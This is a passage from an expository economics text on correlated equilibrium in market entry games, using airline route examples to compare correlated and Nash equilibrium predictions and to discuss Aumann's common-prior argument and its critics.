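In the ring's only Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 0.4 and expects to earn 0, while the correlated equilibrium gives each firm 1/3. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows more generally that when three or more players randomise in a Nash equilibrium, then for any given measure, such as total profit, some correlated equilibrium almost always does better. So when three or more firms all randomise in a Nash equilibrium, correlation can raise profits as well as change who enters.

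### The shape of the set

The obedience constraints are linear in the probabilities, so any weighted average of two distributions that satisfy them also satisfies them. The set of correlated equilibria is therefore convex. It contains every Nash equilibrium, so it also contains every mixture of them. The set of Nash equilibria is usually not convex. For example, a fair coin toss between "only airline 1" and "only airline 2" is not a Nash equilibrium, because the airlines' choices are not independent.

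A set bounded by linear inequalities has flat faces and corners. With two airlines, the four probabilities add up to 1, so three can vary freely and the set is a three-dimensional solid. *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (2026) confirms that, leaving aside exact ties, a game with two players and two actions each either has a single correlated equilibrium or has correlated equilibria that form a solid made of two triangular pyramids joined at the base.

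With m = d = 1, the set has five corners, which are the two pure equilibria and the second, third and fourth rows of the table above. The three Nash equilibria are the corners of the triangle where the two pyramids meet, and mixtures of them fill that triangle. The tip of one pyramid is Aumann's lottery, and the tip of the other is its mirror image, in which both airlines enter a third of the time and the route is never empty. Because the triangle is only a flat slice through the solid, almost all correlated equilibria lie outside it and are not mixtures of Nash equilibria. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (2017) gives the same count of five corners, including two pure Nash equilibria and one mixed, for all two-player games in which each player wants to do the opposite of the other.

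### Finding extreme predictions

A forecaster usually wants to know how likely an outcome could be, rather than see the whole set of correlated equilibria. The probability of an outcome, the expected number of entrants and the expected total profit are all linear in the probabilities that an equilibrium assigns to outcomes. Finding the highest or lowest value of any of them is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, and that value always occurs at a corner of the set.

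For example, to find how often the route can be empty when m = d = 1, we maximize p₀₀ subject to the four constraints. Since p₀₀ can be no larger than p₁₀ or p₀₁, and the three add up to at most 1, p₀₀ is at most 1/3. Aumann's lottery reaches this limit. By the same reasoning, the probability that both airlines enter is at most 1/3. The expected number of entrants is 1 + p₁₁ − p₀₀, so it ranges from 2/3 to 4/3, whereas it is exactly 1 in all three Nash equilibria.

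Wang and Graham use this in estimation. Methods based on Nash equilibrium generally require computing all the equilibria of each game, which can be very hard when the game is large. Wang and Graham need only the correlated equilibria that make each outcome most and least likely, which simplifies the calculation but gives a larger set of predictions.

### How it differs from related concepts

A mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' signals are independent. Aumann describes a mixed strategy as a choice based on a private spin of a roulette wheel. Linking the players' wheels can produce other correlated equilibria.

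Suppose instead that all the firms see the same signal and nothing else. For example, two airlines might both watch a coin toss, with airline 1 entering on heads and airline 2 on tails. Each airline then knows what the other will do, so its own action must be a best response to that. Whatever the public signal shows, the firms therefore play a Nash equilibrium, which is pure if they do not also randomise privately.

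An economist who assumes pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and adds a selection rule already allows for everything a public signal can do, so industry-wide news or a shared custom about who goes first is not enough to justify correlated equilibrium's larger set of predictions. The additional predictions come from firms knowing different things.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, in which each firm must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it. A firm that declines has to choose an action without hearing anything. The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every firm i and every fixed action bᵢ,

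Σ p(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sums now run over all action profiles.

Players can earn much more if they commit to a lottery before learning its result. Forges and Ray describe a game from Moulin and Vial (1978) in which each player has three actions and the only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3. A lottery over three action profiles pays each of them 4 on average. Both players would agree to the lottery in advance, but a player who then learned that it had drawn a bad outcome would want to back out.

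In an entry game, however, the two concepts are the same, as Forges and Ray note for all games in which every player has two actions. An airline that declines and always enters acts differently from an obedient one only when it would have heard "stay out". Its gain from declining is therefore p₀₀m₁ − p₀₁d₁, the same as its gain from disobeying "stay out". An economist would have to treat the concepts separately if firms could stay out, open a small store or open a large one.

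Rationalizability is a weaker requirement than correlated equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the rivals' actions, where those actions must themselves be best responses to some beliefs, and so on. On a route with room for only one airline, this rules out neither entering nor staying out. Each airline might enter, confident that the other will stay out, and both would then lose money. Both airlines entering every time is not a correlated equilibrium, because an airline told to enter would know that it would lose d by doing so.

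In a correlated equilibrium, all the firms' beliefs come from the same probability distribution, which also describes what actually happens. Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium depends on this assumption, called a common prior. Aumann shows that the theory rules out very little without it. In one of the paper's examples, two players each expect to win 3, even though whatever one wins the other loses.

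A binding agreement can achieve outcomes that a correlated equilibrium cannot. *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* distinguishes players who choose their strategies jointly from players who choose separately after seeing related signals. Suppose a route has room for two airlines, and each would earn $3 million alone or $1 million if both flew. With an enforceable contract, they could toss a coin and leave the route to the winner, earning $1.5 million each on average. Without a contract, the loser would enter anyway to earn $1 million instead of nothing, and the only correlated equilibrium is for both to enter.

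## Reasons to expect correlated behaviour from firms, and objections

Few markets have a mediator who tells each firm whether to enter. Economists who use correlated equilibrium therefore need another reason to expect firms' choices to satisfy the obedience constraints. Aumann gave the most ambitious one, arguing that rational firms with a common prior will satisfy them even without recommendations. Other economists point to signals that outsiders cannot see, or to conventions that coordinate firms as a mediator would.

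### Aumann's theorem

Aumann begins with a problem that affects even games with only one Nash equilibrium. Each airline should play its part in the equilibrium only if it expects the other to do the same. Aumann wrote that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument". The problem goes away if each airline knows what the other will do, but on a route with room for only one airline, they still need to find that out.

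Aumann therefore assumed less about what players know. His model lists the possible states of the world, each of which specifies everything that any firm might be unsure about, including what every firm does. A firm starts with a prior, which gives each state a probability, and then receives information that rules some states out. Aumann proved that if all firms have the same prior, and in every state each firm takes the action with the highest expected profit given its information, then the distribution of the firms' actions is a correlated equilibrium.

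The proof uses the same averaging step that turned the consultant's ratings into recommendations. Airline 1 enters only if, given its information, its expected profit from entering is at least 0. Multiplying this expected profit by the probability of the information, and adding up the results over all the information that leads it to enter, gives p₁₀m₁ − p₁₁d₁, which must also be at least 0. This is airline 1's obedience constraint for "enter". The cases in which it stays out give its other constraint, and airline 2's constraints follow in the same way.

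With a common prior, the same four probabilities appear in both airlines' constraints. If the priors differed, each airline's probabilities would satisfy its own constraints, but the actual distribution of outcomes might not satisfy either set.

As before, each firm makes a definite choice, and the probabilities describe its rivals' uncertainty about that choice. Aumann illustrates this with a distribution that we can apply to the two airlines: neither enters 30% of the time, each enters alone 30% of the time, and both enter 10% of the time. With m = d = 1, this is a correlated equilibrium. An airline that stays out thinks its rival has a 50% chance of entering, and an airline that enters thinks the chance is 25%. Its rival doesn't know which of these beliefs it holds. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each airline always puts the chance at 50% and its rival knows this, which Aumann found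 "rather unnatural".

Real firms make mistakes, so they don't always maximise expected profit, but occasional mistakes have only a limited effect on the predictions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that airline 1 enters when, given its information, it should stay out. Each such mistake costs it at most d₁, so p₁₀m₁ can fall short of p₁₁d₁ by at most 0.05d₁. With m = d = 1, "both enter" can then be at most five percentage points more likely than "only airline 1 enters".

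Systematic mistakes are more serious, because a firm that consistently misreads its signals may act just like a firm whose prior differs from its rivals'. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos showed that errors in processing information are equivalent to different priors in their effect on players' decisions.

### Do firms have a common prior?

Two airlines with a common prior may still give different odds on the same event, but only because they have received different information. Aumann argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. People treat probabilities as less personal than tastes, since they ask experts for advice about them and criticise each other for wishful thinking. Aumann added that economists assume common priors almost everywhere, including in models of entry and exit, though this shows only that the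 assumption is popular.

Gul (1998) objected in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that the theorem does not support Aumann's claim on either of two readings of the prior. On the first reading, the firms actually held these beliefs at some earlier date and then received their information. But Aumann starts from a Bayesian theory in which probabilities are personal, and that theory does not require the firms to have agreed at the earlier date.

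Alternatively, there was no earlier date. Each airline has current beliefs about what its rival will do, what its rival believes, and so on, and the prior is a way to write these beliefs down. Gul argued that both the common prior assumption and the theorem's conclusion are then impossible to interpret.

An example shows why. Suppose each airline starts out thinking that it is more likely than its rival to get the route.

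| | Neither | Only airline 1 | Only airline 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1's prior** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Airline 2's prior** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **A common prior** | 3/16 | 6/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |

If airline 1's information leads it to enter, its own prior gives a 6/7 chance that airline 2 stays out. If airline 1 stays out, its prior gives a 2/3 chance that airline 2 enters. The common prior in the last row gives the same beliefs, and it also matches all of airline 2's. Since the airlines' decisions depend only on these beliefs, their current behaviour cannot show which priors they started with. The last row is a correlated equilibrium, as Aumann's theorem would imply if the airlines shared that prior. But neither airline held it, and there is no reason to expect the four outcomes to occur with those frequencies.

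An economist with data on thousands of routes cares about frequencies, so this is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

Aumann replied in the same year, and Hédoin (2016) describes the reply in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*. Aumann held that the earlier date can be hypothetical, since axiomatic arguments often depend on situations that never existed. He also proved that players have a common prior if those with the same information assign the same probabilities and all players update by Bayes' rule when they learn something. Hédoin objects that the first condition is already the common prior assumption, stated informally, so the proof will persuade only people who accept the assumption anyway. He mentions sports betting as evidence that people with the same information can disagree.

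Bets also give the common-prior assumption a meaning that doesn't depend on an earlier date. *Correlated-belief equilibrium* cites a theorem by Feinberg (2000): players have a common prior exactly when there is no zero-sum bet that all of them would accept. If two airline managers are willing to bet on which of them will fly a route, and each still expects to win after seeing that the other is willing to bet, they do not have a common prior. This answers the complaint that the assumption is meaningless, but it also makes the assumption look doubtful. Hédoin points out that investors trade shares because they disagree about what the shares are worth, which they would not do if they had a common prior.

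Experience may be a better reason to assume that firms share a common prior. Aumann recalls that Leonard Savage often pointed out that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. Airlines that have watched each other enter and leave thousands of routes might therefore come to hold similar beliefs, close to the actual frequencies. Hédoin accepts that experience can bring beliefs together about repeated natural events but doubts that it does so for social ones, because the right belief about a rival depends on what the rival believes. Airline 1 can rely on past frequencies only if it thinks airline 2 is relying on them too. The common prior is therefore most plausible in a settled industry and least plausible in a new market or just after a change of policy.

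### Can a firm assign probabilities to its own choices?

Gul also objected that Aumann's prior assigns probabilities to each firm's own actions as well as its rivals'. An airline's managers choose whether to enter rather than estimate how likely they are to do so. The theorem also seems to let an airline treat its own choice as evidence about its rival. In Aumann's lottery, an airline that stays out raises its estimate of the chance that its rival enters from 1/3 to 1/2, and it would be strange if its own decision were the reason for the change.

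Aumann answers that the airline learns from the information that led to its decision. In the lottery, airline 1 learns that the letter is not A, which both leads it to stay out and raises its estimate. The model is written from the point of view of an outside observer who does not know what anyone will do. The description of a state includes airline 1's action only to represent the fact that airline 2 does not know it.

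This answer works if different actions always follow from different information. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic game theory*, found that if players have no beliefs about their own actions, a common prior and common belief in rationality do not guarantee a correlated equilibrium. Guarino and Tsakas (2021), in *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, illustrate this difficulty with a simple example that carries over to market entry.

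Suppose each airline has no information and thinks its rival has a 50% chance of entering. With m = d = 1, each is indifferent between entering and staying out, so either action is rational. In one prior that fits these beliefs, both airlines enter half the time and neither enters the other half. This prior is not a correlated equilibrium, because an airline told to enter would know that its rival was entering too, and would do better to stay out.

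Dekel and Siniscalchi exclude such priors by also requiring that a firm's action give no further information about its rivals once we know what the firm believes. In the example, only the prior that assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four outcomes meets this condition.

They conjectured that the condition was equivalent to the absence of a certain kind of bet, and Guarino and Tsakas proved the conjecture. In the example, an observer whose prior is that either both airlines enter or neither does could offer to pay airline 1 a dollar if exactly one airline enters, and to receive 50 cents from it otherwise. Airline 1 expects to gain 25 cents whether or not it enters, and the observer is certain of gaining 50 cents.

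The extra condition matters only if a firm is indifferent between two actions and might take either on the same information. A firm that strictly prefers one action whenever it has to choose meets the condition automatically, so for most entry decisions the condition is a smaller problem than the common prior assumption.

### What is left without a common prior

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, dropped the common prior and assumed only that the firms' rationality is common knowledge, so every firm knows it, every firm knows that every firm knows it, and so on. This leads to a version of rationalizability that lets a firm believe its rivals' actions are correlated. They proved that this version is equivalent to a kind of correlated equilibrium in which each firm has its own prior and chooses the best action after every signal, even one it had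 thought impossible.

Without a common prior, two airlines can both hold false beliefs about a mediator and lose money by following its advice. Suppose the mediator always tells both airlines to enter, but each believes that when the mediator tells it to enter, the mediator almost always tells its rival to stay out. Both obey and lose money.

Common knowledge of rationality still determines the outcome in eight of the nine cases in the table of routes. If airline 1 always enters and airline 2 enters only if alone, airline 2 can work out that airline 1 will enter, so it stays out. In the ninth case, the multiplicity region, any of the four outcomes can happen. Aumann showed that each player in such a game can expect a payoff arbitrarily close to the highest possible. So two airlines might each expect to make almost $1 million on a route where their combined profit can never exceed $1 million.

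In the multiplicity region, the predictions of correlated equilibrium therefore depend entirely on the common prior. When m = d = 1, for example, only the common prior limits the chance that both airlines enter to a third. (Firms might also reach a correlated equilibrium by learning from repeated play, which is a separate argument.)

### Signals that the economist cannot see

Correlated equilibrium can also be a cautious choice for an economist who does not know what firms have seen. Firms may respond to things that do not affect profits and that no outsider records. In one of Aumann's examples, two players went to the same business school, and a third does not know what the school teaches. The third expects the other two to act alike, although they are not colluding and may never have spoken.

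Such a belief can change an entry decision. Suppose an entrant earns 2 if it is alone and 1 if it has one rival, but loses 3 if it has two. A firm thinks that each of its two rivals has a 50% chance of entering. If it thinks they decide independently, it expects to earn

(1/4)(2) + (1/2)(1) − (1/4)(3) = 0.25

by entering. If it thinks they will do the same thing as each other, it expects to lose 0.5, so it stays out.

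Brandenburger and Dekel thought that the right assumption depends on the setting. Independent beliefs suit a laboratory, where players sit in separate rooms and the experimenter controls what they see. Correlated beliefs seem more suitable when players can coordinate through many devices that the model leaves out, "such as sunspots". Economists use this term for random events that matter only because people react to them. Markets are more like this second setting than like a laboratory.

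According to the converse of Aumann's theorem, every correlated equilibrium can result from some arrangement of information among rational firms with a common prior. An economist who knows the firms' profits but not the signals they receive therefore cannot safely rule out any correlated equilibrium, which makes correlated equilibrium a natural choice for predicting entry. Predicting only pure-strategy Nash equilibria would mean assuming that a firm's private signals can affect what it does only by revealing which equilibrium the others are playing.

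This reasoning assumes that the unseen signals are unrelated to profits. A private survey of passenger demand would violate that assumption. An economist who suspects that firms have such information needs Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends correlated equilibrium to games in which firms do not know everything about each other's profits. The argument is also weaker where firms can easily change their decisions. If both airlines stay out because of their signals, each will soon see that the route is empty and want to enter. The signals matter most when firms must commit before they can see what their rivals have done.

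The main objection is that a cautious prediction may be too wide to be useful. Take the earlier subsidy, which pays airline 1 half a million dollars for entering a route where m = d = 1. Before the subsidy, the probability that the route is empty can be anything from 0 to 1/3. With the subsidy, m₁ = 1.5 and d₁ = 0.5, so airline 1 obeys "stay out" only if airline 2 entering alone is at least three times as likely as neither entering. Airline 2 still obeys "stay out" only if airline 1 entering alone is at least as likely as neither entering. The probability of an empty route can then be anything from 0 to 1/5.

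Under correlated equilibrium, the subsidy might reduce the chance of an empty route by up to 33 percentage points, or raise it by up to 20, so a government learns very little about whether the subsidy will help keep the route in service. Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts that exactly one airline flies the route with or without the subsidy, so the subsidy does not affect whether the route has service.

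However, the clear answer depends on the assumption that private signals don't affect what the airlines do. If they do, the route may sometimes be empty, and a forecast that excludes this is wrong. An economist who finds the range too wide can narrow it by learning more about the signals. For example, evidence that both airlines rely on the same public announcements would justify ruling out everything except mixtures of Nash equilibria. The width of the range is a reason to look for such evidence, but it doesn't justify ruling out outcomes without it.

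How much precision is lost by cautiously assuming only correlated equilibrium also depends on the question. Neither correlated equilibrium nor pure-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts which airline will get the route, because without a selection rule either airline could get it every time. Correlated equilibrium adds uncertainty about how many airlines enter.

### Mediators, announcements and conventions

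Some writers identify real things that could act as the mediator. Hédoin describes an account by Herbert Gintis in which a social norm acts as a "choreographer" by linking a random event to an instruction for each person. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has also analysed conventions as correlated equilibria. For firms, the obvious candidates for the mediator are regulators, public announcements and customs about who goes first.

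Whether any of these supports the wider predictions of correlated equilibrium depends on what each firm learns. As the previous section explained, firms that see only a shared signal play a Nash equilibrium each time. Kline and Tamer note that this "public correlated equilibrium" allows exactly the mixtures of Nash equilibria. The table shows whether each of four hypothetical devices supports the wider predictions.

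| Device | What each airline learns | Can it go beyond mixtures of Nash equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
| The airport announces which airline should fly the route | the same name as its rival | no |
| By custom the incumbent goes first, and everyone knows who that is | the same name as its rival | no |
| An adviser speaks to each airline separately | only its own recommendation | yes |
| By custom the larger airline goes first, but neither is sure which is larger | its own impression | yes |

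Berry's rule that the incumbent moves first is a custom of the second kind, so it works as a selection rule for Nash equilibria. By contrast, a regulator who awards an exclusive licence changes the game if the loser is not allowed to fly, and we can then predict the outcome without a theory of signals.

The private adviser most closely matches the mediator in the definition, but two airlines have little reason to hire one, because a public coin toss earns them more than Aumann's lottery. The lottery would also fail if the airlines told each other their recommendations. With three or more firms, secrecy can be valuable, as it was in the ring. Even then, rivals that appointed an adviser to divide markets among them could face action under competition law.

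Private signals are more likely to arise by accident, when firms follow a custom but are unsure how it applies. Suppose two airlines both accept that the larger one should get a new route, and each is equally likely to be the larger. 80% of the time, the larger airline recognises that it is larger and enters. Otherwise it is unsure and stays out. The smaller airline never mistakes itself for the larger one, so it always stays out. Each airline then has the route to itself 40% of the time, and the route is empty the other 20%.

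With m = d = 1, this is a correlated equilibrium. An airline that does not think it is larger puts the chance that its rival enters at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 2/3, so it does better to stay out. Like Aumann's lottery, this equilibrium sometimes leaves the route empty but never puts two airlines on it. No mixture of Nash equilibria can produce this pattern, so it could not arise if the custom were perfectly clear.

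Norms might also help justify the assumption of a common prior. Gintis, whom Hédoin quotes, calls common priors "the product of common culture". People who know they belong to the same community may judge social situations in similar ways, and managers who have spent their careers in one industry could be such a community. Hédoin finds this plausible but points out that it replaces Aumann's argument instead of completing it, since the agreement now comes from culture, not rationality. It is also unclear how merely knowing that they belong to the same community could lead people to agree on exact probabilities.

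Hédoin illustrates the theory with Hawk-Dove (the game of chicken), not with a market. To apply it to entry, an economist would have to find a custom that firms in the industry follow and show that the firms are unsure about it in related ways. Evidence of the custom alone would support only a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

### A convenient concept for the economist

Kline and Tamer's reasons for using correlated equilibrium concern the economist's work more than the firms. One reason is that it covers every selection rule over Nash equilibria. Suppose that, among routes with m = d = 1, 50% have the equilibrium in which only airline 1 enters, 30% have the one in which only airline 2 enters, and 20% have the mixed equilibrium. Then airline 1 is alone on 55% of the routes and airline 2 on 35%, both enter on 5%, and neither enters on 5%. These shares satisfy the obedience constraints, as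 would the shares produced by any other weights on the three equilibria. An economist who uses correlated equilibrium therefore does not need to know the weights.

Their other reason, which also attracted Wang and Graham, is that correlated equilibria are often much easier to compute than a full set of Nash equilibria. The economist also doesn't need a separate step to add the mixtures, because the set of correlated equilibria already contains them.

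These are good reasons to use the concept, but they are not evidence that private signals correlate firms' choices. If firms always play Nash equilibria, the range that correlated equilibrium gives will still contain the truth, because it is wider. In the example above, the expected number of entrants is exactly 1 under any weights, while correlated equilibrium allows anything from 2/3 to 4/3. The set of all probability distributions also covers every selection rule and requires no computing, but it is useless as a forecast because it excludes nothing. Correlated equilibrium is attractive because it excludes a good deal and is still easy to compute.

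Kline and Tamer also cite Aumann's theorem as a reason to use correlated equilibrium for predictions about a new policy, when firms may not yet have settled into a Nash equilibrium. But the common prior that the theorem assumes is hardest to defend under a new policy, because firms have no shared experience of it. They mention rationalizability as another option, which doesn't require a common prior but rules out no outcome in the multiplicity region.

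To show that private signals link firms' choices, an economist would need data that no selection rule over Nash equilibria could explain. For instance, among many similar routes with room for one airline each, a fifth might be empty and none might have two airlines. The economist would also have to show that one airline could have made a profit on the empty routes, since an unprofitable route is empty under any solution concept.

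## Where the two predictions agree and differ with two firms

On a route where both airlines would lose money even without a rival, correlated equilibrium and pure-strategy Nash equilibrium both predict that neither airline enters. They also agree in the seven other cases outside the multiplicity region. Inside the region, they still give the same range of probabilities that a particular airline enters, but only correlated equilibrium allows the route to have no airlines or two.

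### Where one airline's choice is settled

An action is dominated if some other action earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose airline 1 has a hub at one end of the route, and would make $3 million if it entered alone or $1 million if airline 2 entered too. Staying out earns nothing, so it is dominated. In the payoff table, m₁ = 3 and d₁ = −1, where d₁ is negative because airline 1 profits even when it shares the route. Airline 2 has no hub, and m₂ = d₂ = 1 as before.

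Airline 1 would never obey a recommendation to stay out. Its obedience constraint for "stay out", p₀₀m₁ ≤ p₀₁d₁, becomes 3p₀₀ ≤ −p₀₁. Probabilities cannot be negative, so p₀₀ and p₀₁ must both be 0, which means airline 1 always enters. Airline 2's constraint for "enter", p₀₁m₂ ≥ p₁₁d₂, then becomes 0 ≥ p₁₁, so airline 2 never enters. The only correlated equilibrium therefore has airline 1 alone on the route with probability 1, and this is also the only pure equilibrium.

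The other seven cases work the same way. At least one airline has a dominated action, and ruling it out determines what the other airline will do. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, describe the general version of this argument as well known. If we keep removing dominated actions from a game until there are none, both Nash and correlated equilibria give positive probability only to the actions that remain. When each firm has one action left, the two concepts must agree.

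With two firms, this is the only way the two predictions can agree completely. Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* sorts two-player, two-action games without dominant strategies into two classes. Competitive games, where one player wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid a match, have a single correlated equilibrium, while coordination and anticoordination games have infinitely many, which form a solid. An entry game in the multiplicity region is an anticoordination game because each airline wants to do the opposite of its rival.

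The earlier example of the café and the department store is a competitive game. Its unique correlated equilibrium is the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, and it has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. A unique correlated equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that pure-strategy Nash equilibrium makes the same prediction, or any prediction. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, give more general conditions for a unique correlated equilibrium that don't rely on dominant strategies.

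### How often the route can be empty or have two airlines

In the multiplicity region, every pure equilibrium has exactly one entrant. To find what correlated equilibrium allows, let rᵢ = mᵢ/dᵢ. This is what airline i would gain by entering an empty route, divided by what it would lose by entering an occupied one. Airline 1 obeys "stay out" only if p₀₁ is at least r₁p₀₀, and airline 2 obeys it only if p₁₀ is at least r₂p₀₀. The four probabilities add up to 1, so p₀₀(1 + r₁ + r₂) can be at most 1. Therefore

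largest probability of an empty route = 1/(1 + m₁/d₁ + m₂/d₂).

A lottery reaches this limit if it never tells both airlines to enter and leaves each one indifferent between entering and staying out when told to stay out. The constraints for "enter" then hold because an airline told to enter never faces a rival.

The same steps work for two entrants. Airline 1 obeys "enter" only if p₁₀ is at least p₁₁d₁/m₁, and airline 2 only if p₀₁ is at least p₁₁d₂/m₂, so

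largest probability of two entrants = 1/(1 + d₁/m₁ + d₂/m₂).

When m = d for both airlines, both limits are the 1/3 found earlier, compared with 1/4 in the mixed-strategy equilibrium.

The limits depend heavily on the size of the market. In the example from the first section, an airline had a fixed cost of $2 million and earned a variable profit of $3 million if it was alone in the market or $1 million if it had a rival. The next table varies the number of passengers and keeps everything else the same. Profits are in millions of dollars.

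| Passengers, relative to the original route | m | d | Empty: mixed equilibrium | Empty: correlated, at most | Two airlines: mixed equilibrium | Two airlines: correlated, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 0.25 | 1.25 | 69% | 71% | 3% | 9% |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 25% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| One and a half times | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 9% | 69% | 71% |

On the smallest of these routes, an airline gains little by flying alone and loses a lot by sharing. A small risk of meeting a rival is enough to keep it out, so the route can be empty most of the time. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) gives an extreme example in which two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver gains 1 by going alone and loses 99 in a crash, so both drivers can be waiting at once up to 99/101 of the time (about 98%). On the largest route, an airline loses little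 by sharing and gains a lot by flying alone, so both airlines may often enter.

Most of this freedom comes from allowing mixed strategies rather than from private signals. In the mixed equilibrium the route is empty with probability 1/(1 + r₁ + r₂ + r₁r₂), which differs from the correlated limit only by the term r₁r₂. The gap is never more than about nine percentage points, and it is largest when r₁ and r₂ are both about 1.6. The gap for two entrants is also at most about nine points. An economist who already accepts mixed strategies therefore gives up fairly little precision about these two outcomes by moving to correlated equilibrium.

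The two limits also cannot hold at once. Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, work out which combinations are possible in symmetric games when the lottery treats both players alike. For m = d = 1, their conditions become

p₀₀ + 3p₁₁ ≤ 1 and 3p₀₀ + p₁₁ ≤ 1.

A route that is empty a third of the time can never have two airlines, but one that is empty a quarter of the time can have two airlines up to a quarter of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium.

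### The five corners

Calvó-Armengol derives general formulas for the five corners of the set of correlated equilibria. The table shows the simple pattern they follow in an entry game. It lists a weight for each outcome, and dividing that weight by the row's total gives the outcome's probability.

| Corner | Neither | Only airline 1 | Only airline 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium, airline 1 enters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
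| Pure equilibrium, airline 2 enters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1 | r₂ | r₁ | r₁r₂ |
| Route empty as often as possible | 1 | r₂ | r₁ | 0 |
| Two airlines as often as possible | 0 | r₂ | r₁ | r₁r₂ |

Each of the last two corners is the mixed equilibrium with one outcome removed. If a mediator drew from the mixed equilibrium but redrew whenever the draw had both airlines entering, the result would be the lottery that leaves the route empty as often as possible. When r₁ = r₂ = 1, this lottery is Aumann's.

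Four of the solid's six faces come from the obedience constraints, and the other two come from the requirement that p₀₀ and p₁₁ not be negative. According to Brandenburg and colleagues, the arrangement of corners and faces is the same for all such games, so a change in profits within the multiplicity region moves the corners without adding or removing any.

Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004) proved in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria* that the Nash equilibria of any nontrivial game lie on the boundary of the set of correlated equilibria. Others have proved that in two-player games they are corners of this set. Each of the route's three Nash equilibria therefore gives the most extreme answer to some forecasting question, and private signals cannot make that answer more extreme.

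Rudov and colleagues give an example for the mixed equilibrium, in a game with the same constraints as m = d = 1. The airlines fail to coordinate when both enter or neither does. The probability of failure is 1/2 in the mixed equilibrium, higher than in any other correlated equilibrium. The table of corners shows that the mixed equilibrium makes failure most likely throughout the multiplicity region. It puts a total weight of 1 + r₁r₂ on the two failures, while the last two corners each keep only one of these terms, and the weight on a single entrant is r₁ + r₂ in all three rows.

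### Which questions the choice affects

The next table compares the concepts for a route with m = d = 1, with profits in millions of dollars. The middle column allows any selection rule over the two pure equilibria and the mixed one.

| Question | Pure equilibria, any selection rule | All Nash equilibria, any selection rule | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that airline 1 enters | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
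| Probability that airline 1 flies alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Probability that the route is empty | 0 | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Probability of two airlines | 0 | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Probability of either of these failures | 0 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Expected number of airlines | 1 | 1 | 2/3 to 4/3 |
| Expected combined profit | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

As in the subsidy example, the choice between pure-strategy Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium affects the prediction about whether any airline serves the route, but not about which one does.

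Only the expected number of airlines qualitatively separates correlated equilibrium from all the Nash equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium with m = d = 1, empty routes and routes with two airlines are equally common, so they cancel out and the expected number is one. A correlated equilibrium can produce either outcome without the other, so its expected number can differ from one. The cancellation happens only when m = d. On the smallest route in the earlier table, each airline enters a sixth of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so the expected number is 1/3, while correlated equilibrium allows anything from about 0.29 to 1.09.

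### Reversing one airline's choices

The agreement in the first two rows of the table follows from a theorem of Milgrom and Roberts about games of strategic complements. In these games, each player's actions can be ordered from low to high, and a player gains more from a higher action when the others also choose higher ones. Price competition often fits this description, because a firm loses fewer customers by raising its price if its competitors raise theirs.

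An entry game is the opposite, since entering is less attractive if the rival enters. But with two airlines, we can reverse the order of one airline's actions. We call "enter" the higher action for airline 1 and "stay out" the higher action for airline 2. Airline 1 gains more from entering when airline 2 stays out, and airline 2 gains more from staying out when airline 1 enters. Each airline therefore gains more from its higher action when the other takes its higher action, so the game now has strategic complements, even though the payoffs are the same. Milgrom and Roberts credit Xavier Vives with using this trick for two firms that choose how much to produce.

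Their theorem shows that every correlated equilibrium lies between the lowest and highest pure-strategy Nash equilibria. To find the highest, we start with every player's highest action and find each player's highest best response to the others' actions. Any action above that response is dominated, so we can remove it. We repeat this with the highest remaining actions until each is a best response to the others. Those actions form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. The same procedure from the bottom leads to the lowest equilibrium, which is the same one if the game has only one. Every surviving action lies between the two, and a correlated equilibrium uses only surviving actions.

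In the multiplicity region, the top profile is "only airline 1 enters" and the bottom profile is "only airline 2 enters". Both are pure equilibria, so the procedure stops without removing anything. Correlated equilibrium and pure-strategy Nash equilibrium therefore give the same highest and lowest values for any quantity that never falls as the airlines move up this order. Two such quantities are the probability that airline 1 enters and the probability that it enters alone.

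The number of entrants is not. It is one at the bottom of the order and one at the top, but the two profiles in between have zero and two. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, and this is where correlated equilibrium can go beyond the pure equilibria. (The trick is also limited to two firms. With three, at least two have their actions in the same order, and each still makes entry less attractive to the other.)

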